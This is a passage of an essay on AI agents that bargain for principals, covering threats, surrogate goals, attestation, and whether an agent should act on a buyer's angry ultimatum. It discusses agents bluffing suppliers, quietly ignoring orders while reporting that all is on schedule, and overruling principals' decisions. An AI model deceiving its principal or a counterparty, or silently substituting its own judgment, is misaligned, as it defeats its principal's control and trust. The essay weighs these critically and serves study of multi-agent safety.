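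A delegate can also carry out a threat by mistake. For example, a supplier might offer free delivery worth more than the requested discount, but the agent checks only the unit price and cancels. Suppose 5% of targets who yield suffer the break anyway. This makes yielding slightly less attractive, so 5% of targets resist. The delegate breaks with them and, by mistake, with 5% of the rest. Nearly 10% of disputes then end in a break, whereas a delegate that made no mistakes would have caused none. A human buyer about to make the same mistake might have learned of it from a single phone call.

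### Honest agents with clashing demands

These problems involve a single threatener. Schelling warned that when both sides have delegates, the delegates' commitments can also be incompatible. DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (June 2026) describes two advanced AI agents, Alice and Bob, who never bluff because they have no private information and make only fully credible commitments.

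Each agent chooses a program, a procedure for making demands that can take the other agent's program into account. Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually accept, and otherwise insist on at least half. Before bargaining starts, each agent can commit to some or all of its program, find out what the other has committed to, or wait and prepare. Bargaining begins once both know which program the other has chosen. By then, Alice may have locked in a demand for 50% and Bob a demand for 70%. These add up to more than 100%, so each agent does whatever it said it would do if bargaining failed, which may mean fighting.

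DiGiovanni's follow-up, *Taboo “equilibrium”*, explains how such capable agents could let this happen. Bob could look at Alice's program before choosing his own, but Alice can foresee this and write a clause that demands more from anyone who looked first, since someone who looks is probably planning to adapt to what they find. Bob could instead choose a program that lowers its demands whenever the two sides clash, but Alice can write a clause against that too. If Bob is willing to take the risk, he may do better by committing without looking, and Alice can reason the same way about him.

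The agents also can't rely on thinking alike, because two agents may follow the same theory of rational choice and still model the situation differently or have different evidence. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* raises a similar worry about systems that different developers build separately. One system might favor the deal with the greatest total benefit while the other favors the most equal one, and each might reject the other's proposal.

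A delay in communication is enough to cause a clash. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource and only later learn that the other has done the same.

DiGiovanni does not argue that clashes are inevitable or estimate how often they would happen. DiGiovanni's model also leaves out reputation, which matters a lot to a buyer and supplier who deal with each other every month, and it assumes powers of verification far beyond a procurement chatbot's. But it does show that agents can still clash without bluffs or private information. Two people who had made the same clashing demands could still have backed down. Mutual credibility also sped up escalation in simulated crises between language models.

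### Making failed threats harmless

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk and elsewhere have therefore looked for ways to make failed bargaining less harmful, whether or not it becomes rarer. One approach is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how agents bargain that makes someone better off and nobody worse off, whatever strategies the agents would otherwise have used. The idea is to reduce the damage from conflict while the agents keep bargaining as if the damage were the same.

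The best-known example is the surrogate goal, an extra goal that a principal gives a delegate in order to draw threats away from anything the principal cares about. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, explain it with a business dispute much like this one:

1. Alice wants Bob to leave the local market, and could threaten to spend $100 on negative advertising about his business.
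2. Bob tells his AI agent to care about Alice burning $100 of her own money exactly as much as it cares about the advertising.
3. Alice learns of this goal and believes that the agent really has it.
4. She threatens to burn $100 instead. This would cost her the same as the advertising, and Bob's agent is just as likely to give in.
5. If the agent refuses and Alice follows through, she has burned $100 and Bob's business is unharmed.

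At step 4, Alice has no positive reason to prefer the harmless threat. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of advertising. But this could backfire if Alice overlooks the surrogate goal and makes the ordinary threat.

In the earlier model, a target facing a human threatener and a harm of 20 loses 5.4 on average, of which 4.8 comes from threats that the human carries out. A surrogate goal that worked perfectly would remove the 4.8 and leave a loss of 0.6. The threatener's average payoff would stay at 0.56, because the target would yield just as often as before. A surrogate goal would not help a target facing a harm of 30 and a threat certain to be carried out if refused, because that target's whole loss comes from giving in.

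The threatener loses nothing by going along with a surrogate goal, which is an advantage over refusing all threats. Bob also doesn't have to work out how strong his bargaining position is, as he would if he tried to buy Alice off.

Another kind of safe Pareto improvement is a renegotiation program. It makes its usual demands, but if these lead to conflict with another renegotiation program, both programs propose less destructive outcomes. If the proposals match, they accept that outcome. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, one AI demands 50% and the other 80%, and the conflict would end in the use of a doomsday device. With renegotiation, they still fight for control but don't use the device. Similarly, the packaging companies might fail to reach a deal but avoid a lawsuit.

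A renegotiation program avoids the problem Bob had when he offered to soften his demands, because it never promises to ask for less. As DiGiovanni points out, it renegotiates only if the other side demands the same as it would have without the offer. If Alice asks for more because Bob is willing to renegotiate, his program will not renegotiate.

Safe Pareto improvements can still fail. If both sides expect conflict to do little harm, they may start with higher demands, much as people with insurance may take more risks. So before taking part, each side will want evidence that the other has not inflated its demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk also suggests that surrogate goals may work only if agents adopt them before making other bargaining commitments, and worries that developers could rule them out by accident. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human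 approval, and then a war might leave no human to approve a surrogate goal.

### A test with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could act on a surrogate goal. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumors about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its business directory. In the surrogate version, the company instead threatens to burn the money it would have spent spreading the rumors. Each scenario also had a pointless version, like a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas.

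The aim was for a model to give in to the surrogate threat exactly as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one. Oesterheld and colleagues sampled 20 answers per scenario and compared four methods:

- **Simple prompting.** The instructions explain surrogate goals and ask the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to respond to surrogate threats as it does to ordinary threats.
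- **Three steps.** The model first decides whether a message contains a surrogate threat. In a separate conversation, it translates any such threat into the ordinary equivalent. In a third, it answers the translation without knowing that the original threat was harmless.
- **Three steps with a trained translator.** This is the same procedure, with a model fine-tuned to do the translation.

Fine-tuning matched the original behavior best, with the three-step method a close second and simple prompting far behind. The separate conversations matter because a model may be less likely to give in if the conversation shows that the threat is harmless, and then the threatener would have no reason to make that threat.

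The three-step method had the mildest side effects. In 1,216 other situations where someone might burn money without threatening anybody, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1–5%. Simple prompting changed them by a little over 5% when the model reasoned before answering and by more than 10% when it did not, while fine-tuning changed them by about 9%. Fine-tuning and the three-step method had little or no effect on standard tests of ability, but simple prompting made Claude 3 Opus much worse on some of them, apparently because the model refused more questions.

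The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are old as of late 2026. GPT-3.5 refused to translate so many threats that the three-step method produced usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. In preliminary trials, some models never gave in to threats, while even strong ones often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to serious ones. Oesterheld and colleagues had to write special instructions to correct both problems. Newer models may do better, but a delegate that cannot tell a serious threat from a pointless one isn't ready to bargain under threat, with or without a surrogate goal.

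The experiment also tested only the target's side, so no threatener had to decide whether to believe the surrogate goal was real, although the scheme depends on that belief. Alice has good reason to suspect that Bob's agent won't care if she burns her money. To persuade her, Bob would need to let her inspect the agent or have someone she trusts vouch for it. The honest delegate in the earlier model needed the same kind of proof.

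Even a trusted surrogate goal would not help anyone save face. It works only if the supplier's agent concedes as often as before, so the supplier still gives way under pressure. It may also be harder for the supplier to explain to its board that it cut prices because a customer threatened to burn money. If the supplier refuses, the buyer must still burn the money or let everyone see that the threat was empty.

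## The case that opaque AI delegates make threats harder to read

An honest delegate prevents fights only if the other side knows that it is honest, and a surrogate goal works only if the threatener believes in it. On the third view, the other side will usually have no way of knowing. Suppose the packaging supplier receives a message that the company will drop it on Friday. The message could repeat a furious buyer's exact words, apply a rule that somebody wrote months ago, or reflect a hardened preference of the kind Pan and colleagues measured, in which case nobody at the company holds the position. If the buyer had made the threat by phone, the supplier could at least have heard the buyer's anger.

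### Four things the supplier may not know

The supplier may not know whether the agent was told to cancel or only to threaten. Both instructions can produce the same message, and companies have good reason to keep the two indistinguishable. *Loyal Agents* (2026) argues that training a model to be helpful, harmless and honest doesn't specify how it should protect its principal's strategic interests. It proposes further training in which the agent's reward depends on what a second model can infer from the conversation. An agent trained this way would presumably also reveal less about whether a threat was real.

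The model and its settings are another unknown. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness", which turns the model's output into actions, and a "scaffold", which adds tools and memory. The company could change any of these between one message and the next. It may not even know which model it is renting. *API-TAIL* (2026) proposes an audit to catch providers that sell access to a named model but answer some requests with a different one. This substitution is hard to detect because no single response reveals it, and because honest providers also run the same model with different settings, which changes the text. The supplier knows less than the company, because it sees only the agent's messages.

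A seller may also be unable to tell whether a human can override the buyer's agent. Reid and colleagues note that a harness may include checkpoints where the agent waits for approval, but an agent that needs the buyer's click to cancel can send the same ultimatum as one that doesn't.

Finally, the supplier doesn't know how the agent will behave under pressure, and the company may not know either. Reid and colleagues warn that language models are sensitive to small changes in wording and can lose track of a task over a long exchange. An agent that has handled two hundred routine orders may never have dealt with a supplier who refused. In simulated war games, one of Google's Gemini models was hard to predict.

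Learning one of these things doesn't reveal the others. A supplier who somehow read the order to cancel would still have to guess whether the model would obey it and whether the buyer would step in.

### Why a secret contract commits nobody

Economists studied hidden instructions long before there were AI delegates. Schelling's agent with fixed orders strengthens the principal because the opponent can see that the orders are fixed. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked whether a contract that the opponent cannot see would do the same. Under certain conditions, the answer was no. The game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes as it would if the principals played it themselves. (In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy.)

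In the earlier model, the supplier can't see which kind of agent the buyer has installed, so it is equally likely to yield to either. Carrying out a threat hurts the buyer, so the buyer does better with an agent that they can stop. Suppliers can work this out, so they won't believe a claim that the agent is unstoppable.

Katz's result holds only if everyone knows that some contract solves the usual problems of employing an agent, and that principal and agent value income and effort in the same way. Katz expected these conditions to fail in most real cases. Contract terms that a company adopts only to motivate its agent or share risk could then commit the agent as a side effect. By analogy, a company might forbid its AI agent to reverse a cancellation because it fears that suppliers will persuade the agent to do so. If most companies had such a rule, a supplier could assume the rule was in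 place without seeing it.

*Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Koçkesen and Ok, 2002) gives an example in which a proposer has $6 and offers a responder either $1 or $5. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who plays in person will accept $1, so the proposer offers $1.

The responder can now hire an agent to answer instead. A "tough" contract pays the agent only for refusing $1 or accepting $5, while a "weak" contract pays the agent for accepting either. The proposer can see the agent but not the contract. Offering $1 leaves the proposer with $5 if the contract is weak and nothing if it is tough, while offering $5 leaves $1 either way. The proposer therefore offers $1 whenever the chance of a weak contract is above one in five.

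This allows two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the proposer would suspect any agent of being weak, so the responder doesn't hire one and gets $1. In the other, the responder hires an agent who is at least 80% likely to be tough, and the proposer offers $5. Koçkesen and Ok think the second is more reasonable. Nobody would pay an agent to accept a dollar they could accept themselves, so hiring an agent is evidence that the agent is tough.

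That reasoning applies poorly to AI delegates. Companies adopt them to save labor, so a supplier who meets one learns little about how tough it is. Koçkesen and Ok also assume that the principal cannot renegotiate the contract after the game begins, but a buyer can rewrite a prompt in seconds.

People may not reason this way about human agents either. In *Strategic Delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) ran an ultimatum game with real participants and found that responders received a smaller share when they used a delegate whose contract was hidden. Proposers expected the delegate to be more willing to accept a low offer.

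Hidden delegation can still benefit the person who delegates. *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) found that the benefit depends on whether the agent works under incentives or instructions, whether the game might be repeated, and how likely the other side is to observe the arrangement. The last two could matter a lot in procurement, because an agent that bargains with hundreds of suppliers repeats the game constantly, and suppliers can share what they learn about it.

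### When half the delegates are literal

If Katz's logic holds, no sensible principal will secretly choose a literal delegate. A company can still end up with one by accident, because an angry buyer phrased a threat as a conditional order or nobody added a checkpoint. Suppose that half of all delegates are literal and carry out every threat that meets resistance. The other half act like the human threatener and carry out 30% of such threats. The target knows these proportions but can't tell which kind of delegate it faces.

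The target expects follow-through with probability 0.65, the average of 1 and 0.3. With a harm of 20, resisting brings the target an average loss of 20 × 0.65 = 13. The loss from yielding still ranges evenly from 0 to 30, so the target yields in 13/30, or 43%, of disputes. It resists in the other 57%, and the delegates carry out the threat in 65% of those, or 0.567 × 0.65 = 37% of all disputes.

| | Human-like delegate, recognized | Literal delegate, recognized | Half and half, target can't tell |
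|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-through the target expects | 0.3 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Target yields | 20% | 67% | 43% |
| Threatener's side acts | 24% | 33% | 37% |
| Threatener quietly retreats | 56% | 0% | 20% |
| Threatener's average payoff | 0.56 | 4.67 | 2.12 |
| Target's average loss | 5.4 | 13.3 | 10.2 |

The mixture causes more breaks than either kind of delegate does when targets recognize it. Targets now resist literal delegates too often, so these delegates act in 57% of their disputes instead of 33%. Targets also give in to human-like delegates more often than they need to, so those delegates act in only 17% of disputes instead of 24%. Both sides are worse off on average than they would be if the same mixture of delegates were labeled. Threateners would then earn 2.61 and targets would lose 9.4.

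The mixture causes more breaks than recognized literal delegates do only if more than about 29% of delegates are literal. The result also depends on targets knowing the true proportions. If targets think only one delegate in ten is literal, they yield 25% of the time and the delegates act in 49% of disputes.

The effect of ambiguity also depends on the size of the threat. At a harm of 10, delegates in the mixture carry out their threats in 51% of disputes, compared with 27% for a recognized human-like delegate and 67% for a recognized literal one. At a harm of 50, ambiguity prevents breaks altogether. A target that resisted an unknown delegate would lose 32.5 on average, more than any target loses by yielding, so every target yields. If targets could recognize the human-like delegates, those delegates would still carry out their threats in 15% of disputes. But the targets bear the loss when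 ambiguity prevents breaks, because they also yield to delegates that are bluffing.

In the mixture, a literal delegate earns its owner 0.93 on average, but it would earn 4.67 if the target recognized it, so its owner would like to prove what it is. A human-like delegate earns 3.31 in the mixture and would earn only 0.56 if recognized, so its owner would like to preserve the ambiguity. The third view holds only if literal delegates cannot prove what they are. If they could, a supplier would treat any delegate that came without proof as human-like, and the ambiguity would disappear.

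### Can one agent check or predict another?

The most direct form of proof is remote attestation. As *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) explains, a computer can run a program in a protected area of its hardware and issue a proof that the program is the expected one, unmodified. An outsider can check the proof without inspecting the machine. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes a system called Omega in which an agent's messages carry a cryptographic commitment to its full software configuration. Other agents can check this commitment before they agree to work with that agent.

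Most companies could not use this today. *VET Your Agent* (2025) examines protected hardware, cryptographic proofs and schemes in which several parties rerun the computation, and finds none of them sufficient for agents that rent a language model over the internet. Protected hardware suits a company that runs an open model itself, but the provider of a rented model would have to rebuild how it serves the model, which is rarely feasible for a large service. A protected relay between the agent and the provider could at least confirm what the two exchanged.

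Even perfect attestation would leave two of the four unknowns. The buyer might still be able to call the supplier on Saturday and restore the contract, whatever the software had done. And a supplier who knows which program is running may not know what it will do. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs could read each other's source code before choosing whether to cooperate. Analyzing the code was so fragile that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code.

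Language models read code better than those programs did. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), models wrote programs that took the opponent's code as input, parsed it and adapted to it. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, players write their strategies in ordinary prose and a language model interprets them, which is close to letting the supplier's agent read the buyer's prompt. Few buyers would agree to that, because the prompt may also contain the highest price they will pay. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists mutual simulation and transparency as directions for future work.

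A supplier that can't inspect the agent could try to predict its decisions from its past behavior. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, tested this on 91 bargaining agents that student teams had built for a hackathon. All the agents used small Gemini models from Google, so they differed only in their prompts, control logic and fallback rules. The predictor had no access to these. The researchers trained it on a tournament between 13 other language models and gave it up to 16 earlier games by the agent it was predicting.

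In one game, two agents divided a sum of money that lost value with delay. The predictor had to tell offers the agent would accept from offers it would reject. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly about 67% of the time with no earlier games to learn from and 83% with sixteen. Guessing would score 50%. In a second game, over the price of a single item, the best version improved from 81% to 85%. Asking a larger language model directly for a prediction worked less well, and in the price game with no earlier examples it did no better than chance.

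So hidden instructions affect an agent's behavior in ways that another machine can learn to detect. This is evidence against the third view, at least for routine bargaining. But a supplier that negotiates once a month would need more than a year to collect sixteen games, and the company might change the model in the meantime. Shapira and colleagues tested ordinary offers and replies. Costly threats are rarer, so a supplier will have few past examples of what this agent did when somebody called its bluff.

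### Vagueness that leaves nobody choosing

Strategic ambiguity depends on someone keeping the right to decide later. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein of terrible consequences if Iraq used chemical weapons. Bush did not say whether he meant a nuclear attack, so he could still decide whether to order one.

A supplier can be as unsure about what a machine will do as about what a person will do, but uncertainty about a machine may not give anyone a way to back down. For example, the buyer's agent may be certain to cancel on Friday, with nobody able to stop it, while the supplier is still unsure what will happen.

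In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) write that a government facing a stronger conventional army might automate part of its nuclear command so that nobody is sure what would trigger a launch, hoping to limit an attack. But automation is software, which is difficult to show to an enemy before a crisis. A government that automates and cannot prove it loses flexibility without gaining credibility, and they compare it to a driver in the game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) argues instead that automated systems make nuclear threats more credible, and researchers have presented members of parliament with an automated threat.

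The Soviet Union reportedly built a system of this kind, called Perimeter, and kept it secret from the Americans. In a crisis, if its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and no order came to halt, the system would pass launch authority to officers in an underground bunker. Accounts differ on how automatic it was and whether it ever entered service. Horowitz and colleagues describe it as still leaving the last decision to a person. According to former Soviet officers, its purpose was to calm their own leaders, who could wait out an ambiguous warning if they knew that retaliation would follow anyway. It could not deter Washington because it was secret.

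A quiet retreat therefore depends more on being able to override the agent than on understanding how it works. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) distinguishes opacity from autonomy in this way, arguing that people can usually restrain or switch off an opaque system that remains under full human control. For example, a buyer who doesn't know how the model works can still refuse to approve the cancellation.

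If the supplier doesn't know about that approval step, the buyer may find it even easier to back down than without an agent. Suppose Friday passes and the contract is still in place. If the buyer had made the threat in person, the supplier would suspect a bluff. With an agent, the buyer may have intervened, but the supplier may also have happened to meet a condition in the agent's instructions, or the software may have failed.

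How much cover this gives depends on how often literal delegates fail to act. If they never fail, it gives none, because a lapsed threat proves that the delegate was human-like, and the probability of follow-through that the supplier expects next time drops from 0.65 to 0.3. If literal delegates fail one time in five, the supplier initially expects follow-through with probability 0.55, the average of 0.8 and 0.3. After a threat lapses, the chance that the delegate is literal is (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7), or 22%, so the supplier expects follow-through with probability 0.41 next time. The buyer keeps some credibility, but only because the agent's unreliability had already made the original threat less believable.

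A buyer might also pretend to have less control than they do. *Lying about Delegation* (2015) reports an experiment in which a proposer could let a third party decide how to split some money, and the responder couldn't verify who had decided. A significant number of proposers made the decision themselves and claimed to have delegated it. If buyers do the same with AI agents, suppliers will learn to discount the claim that nobody can stop the cancellation, even when it is true.

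There is a little evidence on how people handle this kind of uncertainty. *Algorithmic Stability* describes two crisis games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, ran in 2023 with 29 national security professionals. One group received an estimate of how far a rival nuclear power had adopted AI, and the other was told that this was unknown. Their choices in the opening crisis did not differ significantly, though with so few players the games could easily have missed a real effect. The players without the estimate did make more diplomatic approaches, because they wanted to reduce the uncertainty by talking to the other side. Neither group faced an automated threat, but a supplier who can't interpret an agent's ultimatum might likewise call the buyer, who could then drop the threat before Friday.

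## Should a faithful delegate carry out a threat made in anger?

If the supplier calls, the buyer gets a chance to drop the threat. On the fourth view, that call should be unnecessary, because an intent-aligned delegate would realize, as an experienced assistant would, that the buyer spoke in anger and didn't mean the threat. It would leave the contract alone on Friday.

That is hard to turn into instructions for an agent, because an angry order can mean several things.

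### Said, wanted and endorsed

Four questions about the buyer's order can have different answers.

- What did the buyer say? The words order only a message, not a cancellation.
- What did the buyer want said? Perhaps exactly those words, or perhaps anything that would frighten the supplier into a discount.
- What did the buyer want done if the supplier refused? A bluffer wants nothing done. A buyer who has had enough wants the contract cancelled.
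- What would the buyer endorse later? By Monday, the buyer may wish that the agent had never sent the message.

A calm buyer who makes a sincere threat intends to carry it out, while a bluffer knowingly threatens something they don't intend to do. Bluster is harder for an agent to interpret because the buyer hasn't yet decided whether to follow through. An angry buyer can also be sincere, wanting the supplier gone on Tuesday but being appalled the following Monday to find that it has gone.

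"Do what the principal meant" can therefore mean more than one thing. The agent could cancel the contract, as the furious buyer wanted on Tuesday, or follow the buyer's judgment from Monday and keep it, at the risk of ignoring a real decision. The definition of unendorsed conflict favors the buyer's considered judgment, but it depends on what the buyer would have approved when deploying the agent, which the agent can only guess.

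### Four policies for the buyer's agent

Here, an agent acts literally if it treats the order as covering both the message and the cancellation, so it sends the ultimatum and cancels on Friday if the price hasn't moved.

An agent that confirms before acting on the threat also sends the ultimatum, but on Friday it asks what the buyer wants before cancelling anything. It therefore doesn't need to guess what the buyer meant on Tuesday.

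A third kind of agent refuses to state a threat it won't carry out, so it must first find out whether the company would really cancel. If the company wouldn't, the agent offers to send something true, such as a message that the buyer is unhappy with the price.

An agent can also question its principal, the buyer, before making the threat. It asks what the buyer hopes to gain and points out that finding a new supplier would take months. It then does what the buyer decides, even if that is to bluff, and checks again before cancelling.

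The table shows what happens under each policy. "Not meant" covers both bluff and bluster.

| | Meant, supplier yields | Meant, supplier resists | Not meant, supplier would yield | Not meant, supplier would resist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Act literally** | Price falls | Contract ends, as the buyer wanted | Price falls | Contract ends, and neither side wanted that |
| **Deliver, then confirm** | Price falls | Contract ends if the buyer still wants it to | Price falls | Buyer says no and the threat lapses |
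| **Refuse empty threats** | Price falls | Contract ends | No threat, so the price stays | No threat, so the contract survives |
| **Question first** | Price falls, perhaps a little later | Contract ends if the buyer still wants it to | Price falls only if the buyer decides to bluff | Contract survives, with or without a failed bluff |

In this table, confirming looks best for the buyer because the buyer wins whenever the supplier yields, and the agent never ends a contract against the buyer's wishes. But the table holds the supplier's reaction fixed, and a supplier who knows the agent's policy will react to it.

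The earlier model can allow for that. Carrying out the threat would again cost the target 20, and the buyer now means the 30% of threats that the human threatener carries out. Questioning persuades the buyer to drop half of the empty threats, though that figure is invented. Suppliers know which policy they face, and the percentages are shares of all disputes.

| | Threat sent | Supplier yields | Contract ends | Buyer's average payoff |
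|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Act literally** | 100% | 67% | 33% | 4.67 |
| **Deliver, then confirm** | 100% | 20% | 24% | 0.56 |
| **Refuse empty threats** | 30% | 20% | 10% | 1.40 |
| **Question first** | 65% | 20% | 21% | 0.75 |

Under the last three policies, the supplier yields in the same 20% of disputes. Dropping empty threats means sending fewer threats, but suppliers believe each remaining one more. These two effects cancel exactly because the model spreads the supplier's loss from yielding evenly; with other distributions they would only partly cancel. In this model, then, bluffing wins the buyer no extra concessions overall. It only makes suppliers resist more of the threats the buyer means, and contracts end when they do.

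Like the honest delegate earlier, an agent that refuses empty threats helps the buyer only if suppliers know about the policy. If they don't, the buyer's average payoff falls to −0.84. Confirming works without a reputation because it works the same way as a human buyer's threats.

The agent's default when the buyer doesn't reply matters about as much as whether it asks the buyer to confirm. If the buyer fails to reply one time in three, and the agent does nothing in those cases, follow-through falls from 0.3 to 0.2 and the average payoff drops to 0.29. If the agent cancels the contract in those cases instead, follow-through rises to 0.53. Suppliers who still expect 0.3 then lose the contract in 43% of disputes, more often than they would with a delegate they knew to be literal.

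### Waiting for the anger to pass

The argument for discretion is that anger fades within days, but a company that cancels a contract may lose its supplier for good. If the buyer was serious, waiting over the weekend gives up very little, since the agent can still cancel on Monday.

In the game of chicken, the buyer loses 10 if the deal breaks down and 1 by retreating, so the buyer loses 9 more if the agent cancels against the buyer's wishes than if it lets the threat lapse. Suppose the buyer loses 1, in delay and lost face, when the agent fails to carry out a threat the buyer meant. An agent that cannot reach the buyer should then cancel only if it is more than 90% sure that the buyer meant the threat. If that loss is 3 instead, the threshold is 75%. It falls further when delay does more harm, as in an auction that closes on Friday, so an agent that always waits would serve some principals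 badly.

Human aides have used this kind of discretion, even in the White House. H. R. Haldeman, chief of staff to US President Richard Nixon, described it in his 1978 memoir *The Ends of Power*. Nixon would order him to bar the press from the presidential plane, or to have a senator who had criticized the Vietnam War watched around the clock. Haldeman would say he was working on it, then delay. Eventually Nixon would guess that Haldeman had done nothing, Haldeman would admit it, and Nixon would agree that this was for the best.

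After hijackers took an American airliner to Damascus in August 1969, Nixon ordered an air strike on the airport. His defense secretary, Melvin Laird, later said that he had blamed bad weather for delaying the strike and that Nixon had let the matter drop.

The special counsel Robert Mueller, who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 election, described more recent cases in his 2019 report. He concluded that President Donald Trump's efforts to influence the investigation mostly failed, largely because the people around Trump declined to carry out his orders. In June 2017 Trump twice phoned the White House counsel, Don McGahn, and told him to get Mueller removed. McGahn left Trump with the impression that he would act, did nothing and prepared to resign. When they next met, Trump didn't ask about it. (Trump has denied giving the order.)

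A month later, Trump told his chief of staff, Reince Priebus, to obtain the attorney general's resignation. Priebus said he would, without intending to. Later that day he called Trump to argue that other senior officials would resign too. Trump agreed to wait until after the Sunday talk shows, and by the end of the weekend he had given up the idea. Although Priebus had at first deceived his principal, he succeeded by questioning him.

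These cases show that powerful people give orders they are later content to see ignored, but not how often an aide's judgment is right. Most of the accounts come from the aides themselves, who are unlikely to write about sensible orders they wrongly ignored. Haldeman didn't stop every bad order, either. On June 23, 1972, he proposed using the CIA to block the FBI's investigation of the Watergate break-in, Nixon agreed, and Haldeman helped carry out the plan that day. The tape of their conversation forced Nixon's resignation two years later.

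The aides also had different reasons for holding back. Haldeman thought Nixon would later be glad of the delay. McGahn had little reason to doubt that Trump meant an order he had given twice, and refused because he thought the order was wrong. Permission to interpret a principal's angry orders doesn't extend to overruling deliberate ones, although an outsider may not be able to tell which the delegate is doing.

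### What discretion costs

In the game of chicken, the supplier should give way if it thinks the chance that the buyer will carry out a threat is above 18%. The buyer's anger can push the supplier's estimate past that point. But if the supplier knows that the agent always waits for its principal to calm down before carrying out a threat, the anger matters much less, and the estimate may fall back below 18% even though the agent delivers every threat word for word.

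Sincere threats also lose credibility if the agent sometimes mistakes them for bluster. Suppose it never carries out an empty threat but wrongly drops one in three sincere ones. In the earlier model, follow-through falls from 0.3 to 0.2. Suppliers who know this yield in 13% of disputes instead of 20%, and the buyer's average payoff falls from 0.56 to 0.29. Breaks also fall, from 24% to 17%, so the agent reduces conflict partly to the buyer's detriment. An agent that made no such mistakes would leave the buyer no worse off than bargaining in person, because people also drop their own empty threats.

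This kind of mistake also takes a decision away from the buyer. The agent may be unaware of a good reason for the company to leave a supplier, such as a quality problem the buyer discussed over lunch. An agent that treats a raised voice as evidence of bluffing would most often overrule hot-tempered people, even when they have thought the matter through.

Discretion can involve deception as well. Haldeman told Nixon that he was working on orders he was ignoring, and an agent that quietly drops a cancellation while reporting that everything is on schedule would deceive the buyer in the same way. Under the confirming policy, the agent is candid with the buyer but may mislead the supplier. If it writes "We will drop you on Friday" after the buyer has said this is a bluff, it asserts something it has good reason to think false.

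The agent could instead write, "The buyer has asked me to tell you that the company will leave on Friday." This is true even if the buyer is bluffing. But the agent would have to use this wording for every threat, because if it vouched for only the sincere ones, suppliers would soon learn to ignore the rest.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec is closest to a mix of questioning and confirming. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand intentions and values so that they can use good judgment where their instructions run out. That reasoning would rule out treating an angry outburst as complete instructions.

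The document also limits that judgment. In a passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI warns the model not to treat its prediction of what users might eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". An agent may expect the buyer to calm down by Monday, but it can't act as if the buyer has already changed their mind.

According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model comparing job offers may rely on priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it states those assumptions and lets the user correct them. The buyer's agent could fill in a missing intention the same way, by writing, "I've assumed that you don't want me to cancel on Friday. Tell me if that's wrong." A buyer who is embarrassed by the threat can then drop it without replying, while one who meant it can correct the agent in a few seconds.

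Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes three examples from the document that involve acting for someone:

- A user tells the model to get a $150 ticket-change fee waived by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travelers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It must admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.
- Before booking a business trip, the model agrees on limits with the user, in this case $4,000 and 24 hours. It may not go beyond them even if doing so would serve the user's interests.
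- A user lets the model pay a vendor's recurring bills under $5,000 without asking. It must still stop if the vendor's bank details change from one month to the next.

The examples don't concern threats, so applying them to the ultimatum is an inference. The airline case counts against bluffing, since a model that may not invent a bereavement presumably may not invent a rival supplier. The case against making a threat is less clear, because a threat describes the buyer's intentions, which the buyer can change, and the buyer may well have ordered it word for word. The bank-details case suggests that general permission to manage suppliers doesn't cover a sudden order to drop an essential one.

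An agent could also handle anger the way OpenAI's model is meant to handle impulsive orders for sweets. The model questions such an order before placing it but, according to Clubic, shouldn't check when the same user orders cupcakes for their child's class. A buyer could tell the agent while calm never to let them drop a supplier in a rage. If the buyer angrily ordered it to do so on Friday, the agent would ask once and then obey. It wouldn't need to ask about a change of supplier planned months ahead.

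The Model Spec's sections on honesty and harm would rule out Haldeman's method. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that models should be truthful about what they know and do, and should consider the foreseeable consequences of their actions. An agent that follows this guidance can decline to carry out a threat, or delay it, but it must say so.

Anthropic's constitution similarly asks its Claude models to read a request neither too literally nor too liberally and to look for the goal behind it. If Claude won't help with something, it should say so instead of quietly doing a worse job. It should also be considerate and honest towards the other party in a negotiation, without representing that party's interests, and bluffing is hard to reconcile with that honesty.

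The constitution also advises raising concerns before starting a task, because stopping halfway can do more harm than either finishing or never beginning. Its example is a surgeon, who should decline an operation beforehand rather than stop in the middle. An ultimatum is similar, because the buyer loses credibility if the agent sends it and then drops it. This favors questioning the threat before sending it over confirming it on Friday.

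### How people instruct negotiating agents

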